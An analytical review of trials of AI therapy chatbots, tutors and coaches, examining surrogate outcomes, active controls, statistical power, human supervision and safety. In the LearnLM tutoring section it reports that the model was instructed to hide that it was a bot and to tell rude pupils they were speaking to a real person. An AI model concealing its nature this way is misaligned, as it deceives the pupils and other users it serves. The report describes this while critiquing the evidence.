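The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in when they rated their loneliness. About 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, who could earn a much larger bonus. If those who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for missing answers and got similar results, but the adjustments can't fully rule out this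 problem.

The experiment also didn't test AI therapists, tutors or coaches. Whether they make people lonelier probably depends on what they replace. A student who gives up a weekly therapy group for a chatbot stops seeing the other members, while one who would otherwise have used a workbook alone at home loses no company.

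## Session ratings and practice scores as substitutes for outcomes

Researchers need months to find out whether a course of therapy worked, but an expert can judge a single session from its transcript. Some developers therefore show that an AI's sessions look as good as a human therapist's, and infer that its effects are as good too. This makes the session rating a surrogate outcome, as weight and blood sugar were for diabetes in the Sweetch trial. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a 2025 review, covered 55 papers on language models in mental health care, of which only four assessed effects on treatment-related measures.

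Suppose that therapists whose sessions are rated one standard deviation (SD) above average have clients who finish 0.2 SD better off than average, and that an AI's sessions are also rated one SD above average. To conclude that the AI's clients will also finish 0.2 SD better off, we have to assume both that ratings predict outcomes among human therapists and that an AI does as much good as a human with the same rating. If clients do 0.3 SD worse with the AI than with an equally rated human, perhaps because they quit sooner, they will finish 0.1 SD worse off than the average therapist's clients, even though the AI's sessions are rated higher.

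### The Limbic study

A prominent example comes from Limbic, which sells AI products to health services. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 227 people had text conversations with one of three kinds of therapist: a general-purpose language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with Limbic's system added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT, without being told who or what had conducted each session.

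*An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, an article from the children's mental health company Emora Health, compares the added system to a clinical supervisor. The system checks the client's messages for emotions and signs of danger, revises the model's draft replies, and guides the session through set stages, from agreeing on an agenda to closing the conversation.

Limbic reports that models with the added system scored 43 per cent higher than the plain models and outscored the human therapists on every aspect of competence. About 74 per cent of the sessions run by models with the system scored high enough to rank in the top tenth of human sessions. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, the average AI session would score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average human one. Participants, however, rated the AI and the therapists about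 equally.

According to Emora Health, the human group consisted of only six therapists, who conducted 26 sessions, one per participant. The top tenth of 26 sessions is two or three, so the 74 per cent figure depends heavily on how good those few happened to be. The therapists also had to work by text, which is slower than talking and hides the client's voice and face.

The scale may also favour Limbic's system. Sessions earn marks for setting an agenda and keeping to it, for example, and the system is built to take every session through an agenda. That would be a fair advantage if sessions with these features help clients more, but the trial didn't measure whether anyone recovered.

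Limbic's team led the study, according to the company's press release, which City AM published as *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. Preregistration and blind rating made it harder for the team to favour its product, but Limbic profits from a good result.

Rollwage and colleagues measured recovery in a separate analysis of 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Over about ten weeks, 52 per cent of the users with the most exposure to the added system recovered, compared with 33 per cent of those with less exposure. These results fit the claim that the system helps, and they cover a realistic period.

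However, nobody assigned users to different amounts of exposure. The system is most active during structured therapy sessions and least active in open conversation, so people with high exposure had probably worked through the structured sessions. They may have been more motivated, like the heavy users of other products. The bias could also run the other way if the system is more active with people in greater difficulty. Limbic could have avoided both problems by switching the system on for a random half of its users.

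Some of these users were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, a British public service, and were seeing a human therapist while they used the app. Their recovery may be evidence that the app helps as an addition to therapy, but it can't show that the app works as a substitute for a therapist.

### Competence and outcomes in human therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have long studied whether better sessions lead to better outcomes. They distinguish *adherence* (how far a therapist uses the techniques a treatment prescribes) from *competence* (how skilfully the therapist uses them). *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 62 studies of face-to-face therapy and summarised earlier reviews. The table below gives the correlations between competence and outcome. The last column shows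 how much better an AI rated 1.9 SD above human therapists would do if each correlation were entirely causal and applied equally to AI.

| Review | Correlation of competence with outcome | Predicted advantage of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues (2010), 36 studies | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.13 SD |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014), seven CBT studies | 0.24 | 0.46 SD |
| The same review, depression only | 0.38 | 0.72 SD |
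| Power and colleagues, 27 studies that ignored differences between therapists | 0.17 | 0.32 SD |
| Power and colleagues, seven studies that allowed for those differences | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 SD |

The predicted advantage of AI therapy over human therapy ranges from almost nothing to the usual estimate of psychotherapy's whole effect, which would make AI therapy about twice as effective as human therapy. The chatbots in the meta-analyses described earlier were far less effective than that, though many were older systems that might have got lower ratings than Limbic's.

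The difference between Power's two estimates matters for AI. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons that may have little to do with technique, such as how well they get on with people. If those therapists also tend to be technically skilled, a simple correlation between technique and outcomes partly reflects their other qualities, which an AI that matched their technique wouldn't necessarily have. Power and colleagues found almost no correlation in the studies that allowed for differences between therapists. But those studies included only 517 patients, and the confidence interval (−0.15 to 0.21) doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.17.

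Limbic could argue that all these correlations underestimate the true relationship. Many of the studies took place in clinical trials, where training and supervision make therapists more alike, and ratings can't predict much when everyone gets a similar score. Raters also disagree with one another, and *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, a study of CBT, reports reliabilities of 0.51 to 0.74 for its competence ratings, where 1 is perfect. But correcting a correlation of 0.17 for a reliability of 0.65 raises it only to about 0.21.

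Individual studies give mixed support for using ratings of therapists' work as a substitute for outcomes. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) found that competence strongly predicted improvement in a trial when raters used a scale written for that treatment. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) studied two ordinary clinics in Stockholm, where we might expect therapists to vary more than in a trial. Patients improved considerably, but neither adherence nor competence was associated with how much they improved. With 85 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest association.

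Adherence alone predicts outcomes even less well. Power and colleagues estimated its correlation with outcome at 0.06 or 0.04, depending on the type of study, and neither figure was significantly different from zero. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019) found a correlation of about 0.10 in therapy for children and adolescents. These figures may understate the value of the techniques, because therapists might depart from the manual most often with clients who are doing badly. Still, evidence that a company's chatbot follows a CBT manual more closely than therapists do shows very little about how much the chatbot helps. Studies that assessed adherence and competence together found somewhat higher correlations with outcome (0.15 and 0.23), but there were few of them.

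Critics of AI therapy can't infer much from bad ratings either. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) describes research in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees compared one AI transcript with one human transcript, using the same scale as Limbic's raters, and preferred the human's. Two transcripts are too few to represent AI or human therapists in general. Even if they were typical, the correlations above suggest that a provider with somewhat lower ratings could be about as effective.

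### What an AI's rating can miss

Even if ratings predicted outcomes well among human therapists, an equally rated AI could be less effective, because its rating may reflect different qualities. In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) asked three psychologists to compare 27 text sessions by trained volunteers with 27 simulated AI sessions. They simulated the AI sessions by giving a language model the messages that clients had written to the volunteers. The model followed CBT more closely than the volunteers did, but its long replies dominated the conversation and it collaborated less with the client.

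Suppose a scale weights technique and collaboration equally, but collaboration does more to help people recover. A volunteer who is weak on technique could then get the same total as an AI that is weak on collaboration, even though the volunteer's clients would do better. The simulation is limited because the clients couldn't react to what the model wrote. But PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports a related problem in complete live sessions, where chatbots struggled to adapt to individual needs.

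Raters may also recognise AI writing. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026), 54 clinicians rated replies to five invented patients on an internet CBT course. They gave the AI's replies 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the human therapists' replies 3.96, and they rated the AI's as more empathetic. But they identified 79 per cent of the human replies and 63 per cent of the AI's, so the ratings were only partly blind. Some clinicians also found the AI's replies generic and not challenging enough. This might bother clients more, because they would read such replies every day and the clinicians read only five.

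Nor can a rating of one session show whether the client does the exercises or comes back for another.

### Practice scores in tutoring

In tutoring, the equivalent shortcut is to judge an AI tutor by how well pupils do while using it. A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) shows how badly this can mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise maths with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor, with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The students later took an exam without AI.

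| Version of the tutor | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Exam scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% higher | No detectable loss |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the unrestricted tutor was a success, even though its students would have done better in the exam without it. The hints version caused no detectable harm, but practice scores were misleading there too. If they reflected learning, students whose practice scores had more than doubled should have done far better in the exam than their classmates. The trial established only that they didn't do detectably worse.

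Fan explains such results with a distinction from the science of learning between *performance*, how well someone does during practice, and *learning*, what remains after a delay and in new conditions. Harder practice, such as having to recall a method or find one's own mistake, often makes learning last longer. A tutor that removes this effort can therefore raise performance while reducing learning.

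This can happen with human tutors as well. If a parent dictates the answers to a child's homework, the child will get a perfect score without learning the material. But a good tutor usually holds back the answer, watches the pupil try, and gives just enough help for the next step. The pupil still does most of the work, so practice scores are a reasonable guide to what the pupil knows. Pupils would also find it awkward to ask a person for the answer to every question, whereas an unrestricted AI will give it each time. The practice score then reflects what the pupil can do with the software rather than what the pupil can do alone in the exam.

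Later trials had mixed results. Fan cites experiments with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mainly among people who asked for solutions. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mostly among participants who asked the AI to explain concepts. How participants used the AI may not have caused these differences, because they chose how to use it and stronger learners may have chosen better.

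The problem doesn't seem to be limited to experiments. After ChatGPT came out, students on one online learning platform spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Other changes over the same period may have contributed, but anyone who relied on the unsupervised scores would have thought students were learning more.

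An AI therapist could do something similar. In CBT, clients learn to question their own gloomy thoughts. If a client writes that a friend's silence proves the friendship is over, a chatbot can immediately supply three kinder explanations. The client may feel better and the transcript may read well, but the client hasn't practiced finding such explanations alone. Raters can mark a session down for this, since the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale covers *guided discovery*, in which the therapist helps clients examine evidence from their own lives. But raters may miss the problem in a fluent transcript, and only a measure taken weeks later would show whether the client had learned the skill.

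### Uses for ratings before and during a trial

Ratings are probably most useful for identifying very good and very bad providers. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence wasn't consistently related to outcomes across all therapists, but clients of the most competent tenth did best and those of the least competent tenth did worst. Clinicians can therefore reasonably use transcripts to reject an AI that gives dangerous advice or can't conduct a recognisable CBT session, before any patient spends weeks with it.

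Developers can also use ratings to choose which version to test. The 43 per cent difference between Limbic's system and the plain models is a good reason to put Limbic's system into a clinical trial first. During the trial, ratings can help explain the result. If patients don't improve and the transcripts show poor CBT, a better system might still succeed. If the transcripts show excellent CBT, the developers should look for another cause, such as how often patients return.

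Developers of AI tutors can check transcripts for answers the software gave away, and can replace practice scores with a short test pupils take without the AI. Waiting a week or so before the test also helps, because an immediate gain may not last, as in the classroom experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues.

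## What the AI adds to the material it delivers

Most therapy apps contain exercises that people could do from a book, and many of an AI coach's questions could be asked on a form. When such a product beats a waiting list, the exercises or questions may have produced the whole benefit. Suppose a CBT workbook reduces depression by 0.30 SD compared with a waiting list, and an app that teaches the same exercises in conversation reduces it by 0.40 SD. A trial of the app against a waiting list would find an effect of 0.40 SD, but the AI would have added only 0.10 SD.

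Researchers can measure that 0.10 by giving one group the app and another the same exercises without the AI. The Tennessee trial, for example, could have included a group that practiced on Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Ideally, a third group gets neither the app nor the exercises, because without it researchers can't tell whether the exercises helped.

An active control doesn't isolate the AI's effect if it lacks the product's content. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early trial in which students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information, by about 0.44 SD. But Woebot took its users through CBT techniques, so either the techniques or the chatbot could have caused the difference.

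### More use, similar symptoms

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most closely matched comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan, mostly with mild symptoms, to a six-week online CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Each week, people on the course watched a 15-minute video and did an exercise in questioning their negative thoughts. In the AI version, an animated character sympathised or suggested corrections, for instance when someone entered a feeling in the space for a thought. The plain version gave neutral responses such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so their hopes about AI should have been similar.

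Three months after the course, people offered the AI version scored 0.47 points better on a 27-point depression scale than people on the waiting list (interval −0.18 to 1.13), and people offered the plain course scored 0.62 points better (−0.04 to 1.28). Neither effect was statistically significant, and the estimated benefit was slightly smaller for the AI version than for the plain one.

The AI did keep more people on the course. About half of each group did an exercise in the first week. By the sixth week this had fallen to around 30 per cent without the AI and just over 40 per cent with it. The AI group's odds of taking part, relative to the other group's, grew by 23 per cent a week (interval 9 to 39 per cent). Because people who received a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of doing later exercises, So and colleagues credit these messages. But people had to write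 something before the character could sympathise, so the tenfold difference may largely reflect who started the course in earnest.

A separate analysis covered people who had attended at least three sessions. At three months, the share with probable depression was 15 percentage points lower in the AI group than on the waiting list. However, the waiting list included people who would have given up, while the AI group in this analysis included only those who persisted. At the end of the course, only the plain version had shown such an advantage.

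Limbic's researchers found a similar pattern with a language model. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 trial in which 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression received either the company's app, Limbic Care, or a PDF workbook. Both covered the same CBT lessons and exercises, and nobody had a therapist.

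| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in anxiety (21-point scale) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression (27-point scale) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

The workbook's usage figures leave out printed copies, which 10 per cent of the workbook group made. That group also started more anxious, so it had more room to improve. McFadyen and colleagues allowed for this starting difference by estimating the difference in weekly change. Over six weeks, their interval for anxiety runs from 0.4 points in the app's favour to 0.75 in the workbook's, and their interval for depression runs from 0.9 points in the app's favour to 0.3 in the workbook's.

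*AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (2024), a summary on Limbic's website, describes the app "as safe and effective as digital workbooks". The symptom scores support that comparison, but the trial had no untreated group, so possibly neither the app nor the workbook was effective. Depressed people on the Therabot trial's waiting list improved by 2.6 points in four weeks, about as much as Limbic's users did in six. The researchers reply that people who spent longer with either the app or the workbook improved faster, but more motivated people may have recovered faster anyway.

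The summary also links the app's guided sessions, which resemble sessions with a therapist, to lower anxiety and depression. In the journal article, people who chose to do more of these sessions improved more on anxiety but not significantly more on depression.

The extra use may have had little effect because there was not much of it. In So's trial, 47 per cent of the AI group and 40 per cent of the plain group attended at least half the sessions. If attending that many improves depression by 0.30 SD, the additional attendance raises the AI group's average improvement by only about 0.02 SD. Limbic's users spent 45 more minutes on the app than the other group spent on the workbook, but that is less than eight minutes a week, and some of it went on open-ended chat.

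### A coach and a questionnaire

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné asked 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to set three goals for the coming month. One group first talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that runs on the language model Claude. Another spent at least 20 minutes writing answers to questions on the same topics, such as their priorities and what energised them at work. The third only entered their goals. Two weeks later, 323 people gave usable ratings of their progress.

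| Comparison | Difference in progress | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI coach against no support | 0.33 SD | 0.06 to 0.60 |
| Questionnaire against no support | 0.24 SD | −0.03 to 0.51 |
| AI coach against questionnaire | 0.08 SD | −0.19 to 0.35 |

The questionnaire produced about three-quarters of the benefit that Leon, the AI coach, did. If the researchers had compared Leon only with no support, readers could have credited the AI with the full 0.33 SD.

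Leon did make people feel more answerable for their goals than the questionnaire did, by 0.43 SD. The theory of supportive accountability describes how human supporters create this feeling, and Leon's result suggests that software can create some of it too. Schimpf and colleagues estimate that the feeling raised progress by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.04 to 0.31). Their estimate assumes that feeling answerable causes progress, but people who already intend to work hard may both feel more answerable and get more done.

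The questionnaire's 20-minute minimum put people off, and 53 of the 84 participants who quit during the first session were in the questionnaire group. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined, which may also have given the questionnaire an unfair advantage. The groups also pursued different goals. Of the goals people set with Leon, 40 per cent had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 11 per cent after the questionnaire. Even when researchers match the topics, a conversation can lead people to different content.

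### The same conversation with a different therapy

Researchers can also keep the AI and change the therapy. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults and analysed data from 147. One group used ChatMind, a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards what they want. A second group was told to talk to ordinary ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapist. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. A third group only filled in questionnaires.

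| Improvement compared with questionnaires only | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.47 SD (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 SD (0.06 to 0.82) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 SD (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 SD (−0.16 to 0.70) |

On depression, ChatMind was 0.03 SD better than ChatGPT, with an interval from 0.39 SD worse to 0.46 SD better. Both groups had an AI, so this difference measures what the purpose-built design added. The estimate may be close to zero because ChatGPT offered similar techniques without special instructions, or because people benefit from talking through a problem nine times whatever the method.

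Thirty-nine per cent of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the app tracked ChatMind sessions while ChatGPT users confirmed their own. ChatMind users also needed a promotional code to access the app.

Two older trials with students compared MYLO, a problem-solving chatbot, with ELIZA, a much simpler program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* pools them and finds that MYLO's users ended up 0.17 SD more depressed than ELIZA's, with an interval from 0.58 SD less to 0.91 SD more. In the same review, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD compared with a waiting list or a similarly undemanding control.

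### How large a benefit the trials could have missed

The difference between two active groups is usually smaller than the difference between either group and a waiting list, so a trial needs many more people to detect it. In the workbook example, a trial needs about 131 people per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the app's effect of 0.40 SD, and about 2,100 per group for the same chance of detecting the AI's share of 0.10 SD.

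So and colleagues planned for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD. A simple comparison of final scores would need about 1,570 people per group with complete data to achieve that. They had fewer than 400 per group, and many dropped out. Kuta and colleagues based their sample size on a trial in which people delivered solution-focused therapy. They calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 1.24 SD, but a difference between two chatbots is likely to be far smaller.

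None of the four trials can therefore rule out a small added benefit. The last column below gives the largest benefit within each trial's interval.

| Trial | AI product compared with | What the product added | Largest outcome benefit within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| So and colleagues | Same course without AI | Engagement only | About 0.1 SD |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Workbook with the same lessons | Engagement only | About 0.1 SD on anxiety, 0.2 SD on depression |
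| Schimpf and colleagues | Questionnaire on the same topics | A feeling of accountability, no clear outcome benefit | About 0.35 SD |
| Kuta and colleagues | Ordinary ChatGPT | Neither | About 0.45 SD on depression |

(The first figure assumes that the comparison between the two courses was about as precise as each course's comparison with the waiting list.)

In Karyotaki's analysis, a human guide added about 0.2 SD to an online course for depression. The two larger trials make an AI benefit of that size unlikely. But most of So's participants had mild depression, and guides add little for such people, so a human might have done no better in that trial. So's system was also much simpler than a current chatbot. It drew on 28,718 earlier records from users of online CBT, and the project's ethics approval number suggests that it dates from 2015. Limbic's app used large language models from 2024.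 A newer system might add more than either, and the interval in Schimpf's trial easily includes a benefit as large as a human guide's.

### Borrowing evidence from the content

Suppose therapists who teach a set of exercises reduce depression by 0.60 SD, and a workbook with the same exercises reduces it by 0.50 SD. A company that puts the exercises into an app can reasonably expect to keep most of the therapists' effect, if people do them. But an app that matched the therapists would reduce depression by only 0.10 SD more than the workbook, which costs almost nothing.

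If the workbook instead achieves only 0.10 SD, conversation could add a great deal, but most of the therapists' effect must have come from something other than the exercises alone, perhaps their explanations, their encouragement or the appointments. Trials in which therapists used the exercises successfully don't show whether an AI can supply any of these.

A company therefore can't easily argue both that therapists' results apply to its product because the exercises are the same, and that the conversation makes the product much better than a workbook. Its best reply is that people don't use workbooks. Limbic's control group spent 16 minutes on theirs in six weeks, and people have to do the exercises to benefit from them. This is a good reason to expect better outcomes from an app, but in the two trials where the AI clearly increased use, symptoms did not improve detectably more. Some customers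 may still prefer the app at the same price. Limbic's users found it easier to use and more personal than the control group found the workbook, although they did not rate it as significantly more useful.

Even earlier results for the same content may not carry over. In an earlier trial with 60 people per group, So's course without AI reduced depression by 0.65 SD compared with a waiting list. In the new trial, the reduction was 0.13 SD. A company that had built an AI version based on the first result would have started with an estimate five times the later one, even before changing how people received the course.

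## Participants, human supervision and harms in AI trials

A trial of an AI product can include human help that customers don't get. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD when a teacher checks its messages and by 0.10 SD when nobody does. A school that expects the first result but uses the tutor without a teacher checking its messages would get half the benefit it expected. The school's pupils may also differ from those in the trial, and the trial may have been too small or too closely supervised to reveal harms.

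### Tutors who checked every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online maths platform, in class. When they got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of the pupils received a prewritten hint and the other 74 got a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat session to either a human tutor, who wrote the messages, or LearnLM, which drafted them.

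In the LearnLM sessions, one of 17 experienced teachers read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The teachers approved 76.4 per cent of drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji.

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
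| Got any further question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best guide to learning, because pupils answered that question without help. They did 5.5 percentage points better after LearnLM sessions than after sessions with human tutors, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The estimated probability that LearnLM sessions were better was 93.6%. But the outcome was a single question answered the same day, so it is weak evidence of what pupils remembered later. The tutors also told interviewers that they had learned techniques from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

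Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", but no pupil in the trial used LearnLM without supervision. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages over at least 467 sessions, an average of at most about eight per session. If the tutors' larger changes to these drafts had been spread randomly, about 85 per cent of seven-message sessions would have contained at least one. The changes probably clustered in difficult sessions, so the true share may be lower, but an unsupervised AI tutor would be most likely to fail in those sessions.

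Tutors most often changed a draft because of its pacing (44 per cent of cases). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. One tutor recalled that pupils "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". Without the tutor, some of those pupils might have closed the chat.

The tutors found no harmful drafts among 3,617 and only five with factual errors, but the true rate of harmful drafts could still be as high as about one in 1,200. The team looked for errors only among the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor approved. The platform also gave LearnLM the correct answer and a description of the pupil's likely misconception, which a pupil who pastes homework into a chatbot can't supply.

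The pupils didn't know who was writing to them. They were told during the consent process that tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same in both kinds of session. LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot, and its instructions included a sample reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. If pupils try harder when they believe they are writing to a person, an openly artificial tutor would lose that benefit as well as the teacher's corrections.

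The trial is good evidence for a service in which a qualified teacher checks each message. However, 14 of the 17 tutors said the most useful feature of LearnLM was being able to support several pupils at once. A company that wants to save money will probably ask each tutor to supervise more pupils than in the trial, and a busier tutor may approve more mistakes.

### AI that advises the tutor

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite arrangement, in which a person writes the messages and the AI advises. A tutor who is unsure how to respond to a pupil's mistake can click a button to get three suggestions, then use, edit or ignore them. The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 American pupils by text chat over seven weeks in 2024.

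This system produced the four-point rise in topic mastery mentioned near the start of the report, where "mastery" meant passing a short quiz at the end of a session. The researchers had planned to use a standardized maths test, but pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool and got less consistent exposure to it than expected. They estimate very roughly that a full year with the tool would raise scores on that test by 0.024 SD. That is a small gain, but the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

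Tutors clicked the tool about once per session on average, so they wrote most of their messages without it. In interviews, they said the language of its suggestions didn't always suit the pupil's grade. A tutor can ignore such a suggestion, but an AI tutor working alone would have sent it to the pupil.

Both trials compare a person who has AI with a person who doesn't, so neither measured how much pupils would learn without a human tutor. The LearnLM result does suggest that AI can do most of the drafting.

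### The staff behind Therabot and Kai

Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot, sent its replies without waiting for approval, but researcher Nicholas Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

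About 106 people had access to Therabot. At the trial's rate of safety interventions, a product with 100,000 similar users would need around 14,000 over a similar period. Dartmouth says that when the software detected suicidal thoughts, it also offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. A company could copy the button cheaply, but trained staff to monitor conversations would cost far more, and Jacobson doubts that most commercial products have them.

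Human oversight is part of the Kai product. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a support team that is available around the clock and an alert that requests immediate human help when the software detects acute distress. The trial's results therefore apply to Kai as sold, provided the company keeps the team. A rival product without such a team can't rely on the same evidence. Kai's clinicians also depend on the software to detect danger, so they may never see a conversation in which a user only hints at being in danger.

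Studies differ in how they supervise participants and in what they tell them about it. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes one study that told participants no counsellor would monitor them and another that told them a psychologist would. Participants who expect a psychologist to read the conversation may take it more seriously or hide more.

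### Who takes part

According to its ISRCTN registry entry, the Kai trial excluded students who were suicidal or in crisis, had a severe disorder such as psychosis, were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, or couldn't commit to 12 weeks. Participants received course credit and had mild symptoms on average. Other chatbot trials have enrolled even healthier people. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarises a review of 15 trials with young people. Only one focused on people with a clinical condition, while eight focused on people without even milder symptoms.

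Companies and researchers have much less control over who uses a chatbot outside a trial. Psychiatric News' *More than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* reports a survey-based estimate that more than five million Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked generative AI for mental health advice. The Kai and Therabot trials enrolled only adults. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed psychology students in Belgium, 73 of whom had used chatbots for such support. Twenty-one of the 73 were in psychological treatment at the time, which would have disqualified them from the Kai trial.

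People with worse symptoms have more room to improve, so a trial with mild cases doesn't necessarily overstate the benefit for them. Shoshani and colleagues report that, among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57 per cent of Kai users finished below the cutoff, compared with 7 per cent of those on the waiting list. Kai also reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among the loneliest students and by 1.1 among the least lonely, so lonelier customers might benefit more than the trial's participants did on average.

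These results can't be extended to people in a suicidal crisis, even by reweighting, because the trial enrolled none.

### Wysa and the NHS waiting list

Researchers can also test a chatbot with the patients a health service wants to give it to. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) offered Wysa to people waiting for NHS Talking Therapies in London. This version of Wysa combined a chatbot with a library of prepared exercises and videos.

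| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Screened | 2,161 |
| Invited | 625 |
| Consented | 99 |
| Randomized | 76 |
| Lost before the end | 30 |
| Analysed | 46 (30 with Wysa, 16 without) |

About 16 per cent of the people invited agreed to take part, and the final sample was about 2 per cent of those screened. The researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, more severe symptoms or a previous failed course of Talking Therapies. They had hoped for 480 participants but recruited fewer because approvals came late, the funding had a fixed end date, and many patients started therapy too soon to qualify.

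Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it, on a 27-point scale. Wysa could still have the two-point benefit that the researchers designed the trial to detect, because the interval, after adjustment for starting scores, runs from 2.8 points better with Wysa to 3.4 points worse.

Although the control group was described as a waiting list, both groups averaged nearly six NHS therapy sessions during the trial, and everyone analysed had at least one. The trial therefore mostly compared therapy plus Wysa with therapy alone. If therapy produced most of the improvement in both groups, there was less room for Wysa to produce further improvement.

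Twelve of the 30 people given Wysa never used it, though they had volunteered for a study of it. All four people interviewed said the chatbot's conversation was limited and repetitive. A current language model would probably hold a better conversation, but that wouldn't help patients who never open the app.

### Why a therapist's safety record doesn't transfer

In a trial of human therapy, the number of serious incidents depends on the therapists and on the rules they work under. In many countries, a clinical psychologist needs a licence and can lose it for misconduct. Supervisors discuss difficult cases with therapists. If a client seems about to attempt suicide, the therapist has a professional and often a legal duty to act, for example by arranging an emergency assessment.

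An app that follows the same therapy manual doesn't come with these safeguards. Its maker can add crisis detection and hire clinicians, as the maker of Kai has, but then needs evidence that its additions work. The argument is weaker for coaching, because most countries don't license coaches. A tutor's safeguards come mainly from background checks and the school, and the school may still be involved when an AI does the teaching.

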